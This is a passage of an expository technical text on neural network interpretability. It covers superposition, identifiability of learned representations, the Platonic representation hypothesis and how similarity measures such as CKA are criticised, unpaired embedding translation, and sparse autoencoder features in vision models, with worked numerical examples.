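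The small networks show that training can produce superposition, but in 2022 the evidence that large networks rely on it was still indirect. High-level features, such as a floppy ear, are rarer than edges, so the toy model predicts more polysemantic neurons in later layers, and InceptionV1 does have more there. However, polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and nobody could check for superposition directly without a list of the true features.

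### Why high dimension makes superposition cheap

Interference is heavy in the triangle because it has only two dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and about 0.04 in the 768 dimensions of our scan encoder. In the encoder, one active feature of strength 1 therefore changes the reading of any other feature by about 0.04 in either direction, and a small negative b with a ReLU can remove this change.

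At most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in 768 dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. If we pick ten million directions at random in 768 dimensions, the chance that at least one pair has a cosine above 0.3 or below −0.3 is less than one in ten.

However, a network cannot necessarily use ten million features even if their directions fit, because interference from active features adds up. The total grows roughly with the square root of the number of active features, since the signs vary. Ten active features of strength 1 disturb another feature's reading by about 0.11, and a hundred disturb it by 0.36. If one in a thousand of the ten million features were active at once, the disturbance would be about 3.6, several times the signal. Elhage and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the mathematics of recovering sparse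 signals. If features have a fixed chance of being active, the number a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its dimensions, although more features fit when each is active less often.

### Features that need more than one direction

In the toy model, each feature is a single number stored along a single direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Some properties, such as the day of the week, don't fit this well. The days repeat, so a natural code places them around a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, and no single direction in the plane puts all seven days in order. Researchers have found such circles in language models.

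Whether a circle contradicts the linear hypothesis depends on what we count as a feature. We can describe every point on the circle by its horizontal and vertical positions, each with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that codes that look non-linear can often be redescribed as linear codes for more exotic features. But this changes the interpretation, because neither position corresponds to a concept like "Tuesday". A method that looks for one direction per concept may also find seven overlapping directions where the network has one circular feature.

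The most detailed evidence on this for a full-sized image encoder comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They studied a version of DINOv2 that represents each image patch as a vector of 768 numbers. DINOv2 learns from images without labels or captions. Using a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions), they built a dictionary of 32,000 directions, about 42 per dimension. Eight directions per patch accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variation in the vectors.

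Much of this fits superposition. The directions are spread over many units rather than aligned with single ones. Some come in opposite pairs, such as vertical and horizontal lines or white and black shirts. Fel and colleagues treat these pairs as a departure from the ideal of evenly spaced directions, but the toy model also produced opposite pairs for features that exclude each other.

Other findings fit less well. The 32,000 directions are more clustered than random ones, and those that matter for the same task, such as finding the outlines of objects, lie close together in a small subspace. Three directions are active across the entire dataset, whereas the toy model packs features together because they are rare. These three encode whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the picture. A linear decoder could recover a patch's exact location almost perfectly in early layers. By the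 last layers, the position code had shrunk to a smooth two-dimensional sheet, which makes position a feature with two coordinates. When the researchers removed position from the patch vectors, those from a single image still formed a connected, low-dimensional set.

Fel and colleagues suggest that the clustering may come partly from the method, because a sparse autoencoder reduces its error most by placing many directions where the vectors vary most. The finding that the position code shrinks is more reliable, because they measured it without the dictionary.

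A dictionary direction can also have an unexpected meaning. For several kinds of animal, one of the three directions most important for classification was active everywhere in the picture except on the animal. This direction became inactive when the researchers masked the animal, so it was not a background detector. Someone who looked only at where it was active would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the background.

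To explain these results, Fel and colleagues propose that concepts are landmarks and regions rather than directions. A patch on a rabbit would sit near "rabbit" in a region for animals, near "brown" in a region for colours and near "fluffy" in a region for textures, and its vector would be the sum of these positions. Their argument starts from attention, where each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output lies inside the shape with those vectors as corners. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. The set of all such sums is a Minkowski sum, which gives the Minkowski representation hypothesis its name.

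This argument applies to any attention layer, trained or not, so it cannot show that the corners are meaningful concepts. It also leaves out the two-layer networks between attention steps. The experiments give some support, since straight lines between two patch vectors soon leave the region where real vectors lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors do not. Weighted averages of only ten landmarks per image also reproduced the patches at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder. That comparison favours the landmarks, however, because the method fits them to each image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

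If they are right, adding more of a "rabbit" direction would help only until the vector reached the landmark. Adding more after that would push the vector out of the region the network can use. Researchers also couldn't tell from one layer's vectors alone which regions the network had combined, because many different sets of shapes have the same sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, and also of two triangles. Researchers would need the attention weights and earlier layers as well.

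### Two networks that draw the same skull

Superposition explains mixed units by a shortage of dimensions. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that training can produce a disorderly code even when there is enough room for a tidy one. They used very small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so each network draws a single picture. Every unit has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display each unit as a picture too.

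Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program randomly altered the networks that drew those parents to make the next 15. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments described earlier) until its skull looked identical.

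In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, the whole network has only 24 distinct patterns, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network widened the mouth or closed one eye, while in the trained network it distorted the whole skull. The researchers call the trained network's code a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one concept, such as the two matching sides of the skull, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

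Kumar and colleagues also looked at the main directions of variation in each layer instead of single units, and changed all the weights together along random directions. The trained network was still disordered, while the evolved skull still varied in sensible ways. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images. These results address the objection that the trained network may contain tidy features that run across its units, as in the example of ventricle size and age at 45 degrees.

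The comparison is biased, though. Picbreeder visitors chose among random alterations, so they probably favoured networks whose alterations looked good, and the weight tests measure nearly the same thing. The networks trained by gradient descent only had to copy one picture, and reusing a mechanism for both sides gave no advantage. Gradient descent may not be the problem, because in earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, an evolutionary algorithm given a fixed target picture also produced bloated networks.

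For large models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In spring 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's, and could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues take such gaps as hints that a model has separate mechanisms for one skill. The hints are weak because each case had only about three trials, and there are simpler explanations. In the word task, for example, replacing "I" with "you" makes a following "am" ungrammatical, so a model biased towards fluent sentences will tend to change "am" too.

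Studies of internal mechanisms, which Kumar and colleagues also cite, are more persuasive. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board using many narrow rules for particular squares rather than the game's general rules. Gurnee and colleagues swapped directions in Claude and found mixed evidence. Several kinds of question about a country shared one representation, but naming a passage's language and writing in that language seemed to depend on separate representations.

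Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons probably result from fractured and entangled circuitry. The toy models count against this as a general explanation, since they produce both phenomena while giving each feature a single direction. Whether more data would repair a fractured code is an open question. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls might learn that they are all symmetric, or it might just add more special cases. Kumar and colleagues propose testing this in future work, starting with two, four and eight skulls.

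*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms, as the claim that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still differ under intervention. Suppose two networks flag the same scans in every archive, but one encodes age in a single direction and the other uses a separate age direction for each make of scanner. Erasing one age direction could then remove all age information from the first network but leave most of it in the second.

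## Do different networks learn the same representation?

Suppose we train two networks of the same design on the same brain scans, starting from different random weights. Each turns a scan into 768 numbers, but the 12th number may not represent the same thing in both. The difference may be superficial, with one network's representation being a rotated version of the other's, or the networks may encode different properties.

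### Rotating a layer without changing its output

In the earlier example of ventricle size and age, we could rotate a layer's vectors without changing the output because the next step was linear. If the layer outputs a vector h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W, the transpose of the rotation matrix R undoes the rotation in the next weights:

(W Rᵀ)(R h) = W h

The coordinates therefore have no meaning by themselves. A rotation preserves the distances and cosines between scans. But any invertible matrix A can replace R if A⁻¹ replaces Rᵀ, so we could also stretch the vectors, which would change the distances and cosines.

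A ReLU removes most of this freedom. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, so rotating it back gives (1, −1). Without the rotation, the ReLU would have returned (1, 0). We can still reorder the units, or multiply a unit's activation by a positive constant, because max(0, 2x) equals 2 max(0, x) and the next weights can halve the result. Reordering alone lets 768 units express the same code in 768! ways, a number with 1,885 digits. In a transformer, the vectors that pass from layer to layer go only through matrices and a normalising step before they reach a nonlinear function. We can rotate them almost freely, as long as every layer uses the same rotation.

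None of these changes affects what the network computes. A representation is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it apart from such changes. Much of the theory of identifiability comes from the older problem of separating mixed signals.

### Causes that unlabelled data cannot separate

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures. For example, two microphones each record a different blend of two voices, and the task is to separate the voices. If the mixing is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, we can recover the voices except for their order and volume. With two Gaussian sources, the rotation problem returns, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Two such sources of equal variance form a round cloud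 of points, which looks the same after any rotation. But two sources spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and we can tell from its corners whether it has been rotated.

Images depend nonlinearly on their causes. Suppose a scan x depends on two independent causes s, the tilt of the head and the scanner's brightness setting, through an unknown function x = f(s). Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if f can be any function, there are always infinitely many ways to separate x into independent components.

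One way to build a false solution goes back to the mathematician Darmois in the early 1950s. Take the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Replace x₁ by its percentile among all images, and replace x₂ by its percentile among images with the same x₁:

y₁ = F(x₁), y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁)

Whatever x₁ is, y₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. But y₁ is just the first pixel on a new scale, so by this test a single pixel would count as an independent cause of the image. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti point out that we could also mix the pixels before applying the construction, so almost anything could count as a cause.

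Another construction mixes the true causes together. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) describes it as a rotated-Gaussian measure-preserving automorphism. Suppose a scan is at the 90th percentile for tilt and the 50th for brightness. On a standard bell curve, these percentiles correspond to 1.28 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees and reversing the sign of the second number gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives the 82nd percentile for both. Each new percentile depends on both causes. If the tilt drops to the 50th percentile and the brightness stays the same, for example, both new percentiles drop to the 50th. Across all scans, though, the new percentiles are independent and evenly spread, exactly like the true ones. Mixing of this kind also leaves unpaired image translation ambiguous.

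### Twelve thousand attempts at disentanglement

A disentangled representation is one in which each number follows a single factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee one. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere

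∂fᵢ / ∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

A small change in any one factor then changes every entry of f(z). If a decoder g produces images from z, applying f⁻¹ and then g to f(z) produces the same images, so we cannot tell from the images which set of factors is the real one.

The theorem allows any way of generating images, but real images come from a narrower class and networks favour some solutions over others, so a method might still succeed in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of each method's extra penalty, seven sets of images and 50 random starts per combination. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers (here ten) and pushes them towards independent Gaussian distributions. The images showed simple objects with known factors, which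 let the researchers calculate six disentanglement scores.

The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random start. A lucky start with a poor setting often beat an unlucky start with a good one. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They tried choosing the best setting on one set of images and using it on another. This matched or beat a random choice 59.3 per cent of the time when judged by the same score, and 54.9 per cent of the time when judged by a randomly chosen score. Representations with higher scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples.

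The experiments used small autoencoders and toy images, but the theorem applies to a model of any size if it learns only from unlabelled images and assumes nothing about how the images arise. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that the scores differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

### Extra information that fixes the answer

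One solution is to limit the functions f that could have produced the images. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that the factors become identifiable without labels if small changes in different factors always move the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. Even then, if several factors are Gaussian, they can be identified only up to a rotation. Real images may not meet the condition.

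Researchers can also use information about each image to rule out false solutions. Suppose we know which of two scanners took each scan, and the second has a loose headrest. We put both causes, tilt and brightness, on a Gaussian scale where each has variance 1 on the first scanner. On the second, brightness still has variance 1, but tilt has variance 4. Mixing them by a 45-degree rotation still gives independent numbers on the first scanner. On the second, the mixed numbers have a correlation of 0.6, so we can rule out the rotation, because a solution must give independent numbers on both scanners.

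Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner turned this idea into a training method in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018). The network receives each observation paired with an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of recording, and learns to distinguish true pairs from pairs with u shuffled. If the sources are independent given u and their distributions vary enough with u, the learned representation recovers them up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. Under other conditions, the guarantee is weaker and leaves a linear transformation undetermined. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) gives a corresponding proof for variational autoencoders whose assumed latent distribution depends on u, and shows that the model is not identifiable without this dependence.

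A second view of the same thing, such as a video's soundtrack or a second type of scan of the same patient, can take the place of a label. However, the guarantees for these auxiliary-variable methods assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the original proofs don't show how many samples are enough in practice.

Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, can fix a representation up to rotation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse an idealised case. With enough data and a suitable world, the best representation f satisfies

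f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. If a and b each have a probability of 1 per cent and occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is 2.3. Apart from c, the right-hand side depends only on the data. Two networks that reach this optimum with the same constant therefore have the same dot products between inputs, and two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection.

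### Comparing networks by their similarities

To compare two networks in a way that ignores rotation, we can show both the same inputs and compare the relations between the resulting vectors. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced the most widely used measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y contain the two networks' vectors, one row per input, with the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

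CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables, one for each network, that list the dot products between all pairs of inputs. Rotating all the vectors or doubling their lengths leaves CKA at 1, but stretching them in one direction doesn't. For the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), stretching the first coordinate tenfold lowers CKA from 1 to 0.71, although a linear probe could read exactly the same information as before.

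Huh and colleagues used a measure based on neighbours instead. For each input, they found the ten most similar inputs according to each network and counted how many appeared on both lists. A score of 0.3 means that the networks share three of ten neighbours on average. The score depends only on which inputs are closest, not on their exact distances.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than those that performed poorly. They also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures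 from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as similar.

Huh and colleagues suggest that representations converge because fewer of them can solve many tasks than can solve one, because larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and because networks are biased toward simple solutions. The contrastive argument also extends to different kinds of data. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one caption, pictures would occur together as often as their captions, and the vision and language networks would learn the same dot products. But captions leave things out, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the networks can agree. The highest score between vision and language was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours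 out of ten. That is well above the 0.1 out of ten expected by chance, but most neighbours still differ.

Later studies add some support. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models agree on subtle distinctions that match human judgments. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the word directions that the Jacobian lens finds in vision and language models, and finds that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately aligns them. The researchers also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to some of the image patches inside a model that handles both pictures and text. This changed which object the model reported in that part of the picture. Unlike a similarity score, this intervention shows that the second model can use the direction. However, models that describe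 pictures have usually learned from a lot of text too, so this is weaker evidence for agreement between vision and language.

### How much of the agreement is real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more similar even when they have nothing in common. CKA rises with the number of entries in the vectors. For n inputs and two independent sets of Gaussian noise vectors with d entries each, it is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for vectors with 768 entries and 0.80 for vectors with 4,096. Activations vary less evenly than noise, so the effect on real networks is usually smaller. Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 24-layer networks is the highest of 576 scores.

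To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, repeated the comparison many times, and set the zero point at a score that shuffled data would rarely exceed. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

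Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how local this agreement is. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent of the collection and may not be very similar to the original. The neighbours of a photograph of a car might show any other cars. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for DINOv2 and an open language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score means about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries, which is still far above chance.

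Some fall was likely, because finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million is a harder test for any two networks. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent instead of the nearest ten, the score between vision and language stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but order items differently within them. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail is not the whole explanation.

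Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether the trend had continued. The trend partly held for measures of text prediction and common sense. For tests of reasoning and knowledge, however, the newer models were no more similar to DINOv2 than the strongest models in the old trend. Most of this comparison used a fixed set of vision models, so it doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

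A shared design may also make networks' representations similar without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. An untrained network still preserves some of the structure of its input, so two untrained networks can represent the same sentences as similar. A high score between trained models should therefore be compared with an untrained baseline, as a probe's results should be.

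### Translating text vectors without pairs

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested convergence in a more practical way. Many companies store texts as vectors (embeddings) from a text encoder, and separately trained encoders have separate latent spaces. Jha and colleagues trained a network, vec2vec, to translate between two of these spaces, using a million vectors from each. The vectors came from different texts, so the network had no matched pairs to learn from.

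The network maps both kinds of vector into a shared space and from there into either original space. It is trained to make translated vectors statistically indistinguishable from real ones and to recover the original when a vector is translated there and back. It must also rebuild a vector in its own space and keep the dot products between translated vectors consistent with those in the target space. When the researchers removed either the dot-product or the round-trip requirement in a test on one pair of encoders, the share of correct matches fell from 91 per cent to zero.

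GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite are text encoders. The researchers tested whether a translated vector was closer to the target encoder's vector for the same text than to its vectors for thousands of other texts. They trained the network on questions and Wikipedia answers, and also tested it on patient records.

| Translation | Correct match, Wikipedia data | Correct match, patient records |
|---|---|---|
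| Granite to GTR | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% |

The 100 per cent in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Stella and GTE build on the same earlier model and their vectors matched perfectly on the Wikipedia data even without translation. For the other three pairs, untranslated vectors matched no better than chance on that data. For translations to and from CLIP, the share of correct matches ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

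The translations work well enough to be a security risk. Someone who stole only a database of vectors could translate them into a known encoder's space and recover some of the original content. For some pairs of encoders, Jha and colleagues extracted information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of company emails.

This success is consistent with the impossibility results because vec2vec benefits from structure that the theorems don't assume. If the vectors formed a perfectly round cloud, preserving the dot products would still allow any rotation. Real text vectors form an irregular cloud with dense and sparse regions, so only one or a few rotations make two such clouds match. Jha and colleagues take the results as strong evidence for a universal geometry of text. The evidence is good for encoders trained on similar text for similar purposes, but the match can weaken quickly outside those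 conditions, as it did with the patient records and CLIP.

### Shared relations and separate parts

Even when two networks have very similar representations, their individual units may not have the same interpretation. If one scan encoder has separate units for age and ventricle size, and a second encoder uses the same code rotated by 45 degrees, their CKA is 1 and every scan has the same neighbours in both. To reuse labels from the first encoder's units, we would have to find the rotation and apply the labels to directions in the second encoder rather than to its units.

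Networks share some individual parts. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and colleagues, who found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. Finding them requires comparing units directly, because CKA and the neighbour score don't depend on how a network divides its representation into parts. That division can be uncertain even within one network, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different dictionaries.

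Agreement also doesn't show that the shared relations matter to a doctor. If most of the older patients in an archive were scanned on one machine, two encoders could both place scans from that machine close together. Their similarity score would be high, and both could be using the scanner as a proxy for age.

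## How well do sparse autoencoders recover understandable features?

If a layer stores features in superposition, its units are the wrong parts to interpret, and nothing in the network indicates which directions would be better. To find such directions, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the layer's activations. Training needs no labels, so an SAE can find properties that nobody thought to probe for. But for the same reason, training does not test whether a direction corresponds to anything a person would recognise, or to anything the original network uses.

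### Building and labelling a dictionary

Researchers first run many images through the network and record the activation vectors of one layer. The SAE's encoder turns each vector a into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of a:

z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

â = W_d z + b_d

Each entry of z multiplies its own column of W_d, so the columns form a dictionary of directions, and z gives the amount of each. Training minimises

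loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes most entries of z to zero.

In the earlier triangle example, a layer with two dimensions stores three features along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the SAE has found these directions and also uses them as the rows of W_e, with each entry of b_e at −0.05 and b_d at zero. For a = (1, 0.05), the encoder computes 0.95, −0.51 and −0.59 before the ReLU, so z = (0.95, 0, 0) and â = (0.95, 0). The squared error is 0.005. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.095, so the loss is 0.100. Using z = (1.03, 0.06, 0) would reproduce a exactly, but the penalty alone would be 0.109, so using one feature with a small error gives a lower loss.

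The penalty also shrinks the entry from 1 to 0.95. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries. With k = 1 and no bias, it gives z = (1, 0, 0) and an error of 0.0025. Other common designs are BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each entry; and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

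Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the basic design to a network that classifies aircraft. The network turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors with 768 entries each, and the SAE reconstructed each vector from a dictionary of 8,192 directions. On new photographs, its explained variance was 0.998, meaning its squared error was 0.2 per cent of the squared error from always predicting the average vector.

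To label a feature, Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most. One feature responded mainly to the struts between the wings of biplanes. Another responded mainly to rear landing gear, but sometimes to engines, and only on the Boeing 737. Both are among a handful that Sharma picked because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show how common such features are.

### What SAEs have found in vision models

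Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran four groups of experiments in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. In one, they trained a linear classifier on ImageNet photographs, using either an encoder's vectors or the SAE's entries as input, and tested it on pictures of the same classes in other styles. The table gives the percentage accuracy without and with the SAE.

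| Encoder | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation, but accuracy rose in only five of the twelve comparisons, and the largest change was a fall of almost nine points. The classifier that used SAE features also had eight times as many inputs as the one it was compared with.

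Their experiments on DINOv2's intermediate layers are more convincing. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, so a feature that responds to several classes may correspond to a category above them. Olson and colleagues measured what share of a category's classes activated each feature. Across all layers, 479 of the 491,520 SAE features covered more than 99 per cent of a category, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's own 61,440 units. That is still only about one in a thousand SAE features. In one late layer, they found features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

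For the third group, Olson and colleagues used LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures. They asked it in words what a clock was, then showed it a picture of one and asked it to describe the object without naming it. Many of the same SAE features were highly active in both cases. This could reflect a representation shared by text and images, but the second set of activations came from LLaVA's written description, so some of the overlap may come from writing about clocks twice. Olson and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

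The fourth group concerned Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The SAE worked on its text encoder, and amplifying a feature there could add sunglasses to a picture or make a person elderly. As a check, the researchers used CLIP to compare 100 altered pictures with their prompts. The average cosine was 0.216 with the original prompt and 0.228 after they added the feature's label to it. The unaltered pictures had a cosine of 0.264 with the original prompt, so the pictures moved towards the label but lost some of what the prompt had asked for. Steering a newer version, Stable Diffusion 3.5, was much harder, and many of its SAE features had no clear meaning. (Editing inside image generators is a subject of its own.)

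*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal et al., 2024) describes a system that uses labelled features to write radiology reports. Abdulaal and colleagues trained an SAE on a vision transformer's representations of chest X-rays, and used a language model to condense radiologists' existing reports into a description of each feature. For a new X-ray, the system compiles the descriptions of the active features into a report. It was competitive with existing systems on measures designed for radiology when tested on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A doctor can also trace a statement in the report to a feature.

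The labels are the weak point of this design, because a feature that responds to something accompanying a disease can be labeled as the disease itself. For example, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain. If a feature responded to the drain, the reports on the images that activate it would mention a collapsed lung, and the feature could get that label. The system might then miss an untreated collapsed lung, which is the case where a report matters most.

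### Why the most activating images can mislead

A feature's strongest activations may not show what it responds to more weakly, as with CLIP's neurons. Where a feature is active can also mislead, because attention mixes information between patches. A feature can be active at one patch because of what another patch shows, as with the DINOv2 features that were active everywhere except on the animal.

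In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they labelled "Despair" that was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced the activation backwards through the SAE and the transformer to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to it, and the result pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature became active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

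Han and colleagues tested their estimates by adding patches of the original image to a blank one, starting with those that appeared to contribute most to a feature's activation. The activation returned faster than when they started with the patches where the feature had been most active. A mostly blank image is unlike anything CLIP was trained on, so this test is only a rough guide to normal pictures. The researchers also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were active away from the part of the image that triggered them were rare in the first eight layers and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent. This figure depends on their judgment of what counts as a mismatch.

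Finding out what a feature does in the later layers requires an intervention. In the aircraft classifier, Sharma set one entry of z to zero, decoded the result, passed it to the remaining layers and recorded the change in the score for the correct aircraft. This test needs two controls. Removing a random feature shows how much any removal would matter, and decoding z unchanged shows how much the SAE's reconstruction error affects the score. Separately, he blurred the patch where the feature was most active and compared the effect with blurring a random patch. He concluded that the evidence for a prediction was often spread over several features and several parts of the picture.

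### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAE features against existing human labels for images. They used bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 directions on the images' CLIP and DINOv2 vectors.

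For each attribute, they looked for a small group of features that were active on images with that attribute. Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. One feature is active on 40 of them and on 10 other birds, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53. If a second feature is active on 40 more of the striped birds and on 10 different birds without stripes, the pair has an F1 score of 0.8. In the experiments, groups of up to three features consistently matched attributes better than single features did, so we often shouldn't expect one feature per concept.

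Larger dictionaries are more likely to match an attribute by chance, and the score of an SAE with random weights rose steadily with its size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted that score from the trained SAEs' scores. Trained SAEs still did better than untrained ones, but well below linear probes trained directly on the attributes. Much of the annotated information was present in the encoder's vectors but did not appear as a separate feature.

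A feature can match a concept well because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. The images that most activated one SAE's feature for "sports ball" all showed tennis, including one without a visible ball. To test for this, the researchers used an image editor to change a single attribute, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. A pair scores high if the features matched to the new attribute switch on and those matched to the old one switch off.

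This score fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, a test that several established measures failed. One popular measure, how closely the images that activate a feature resemble each other, hardly changed when the researchers replaced a trained SAE with random numbers.

Tests on the edited pictures also showed a drawback of large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, the match with annotations improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs improved with size on the bird pictures. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries, which is reasonable for these encoders and annotations but not a general rule.

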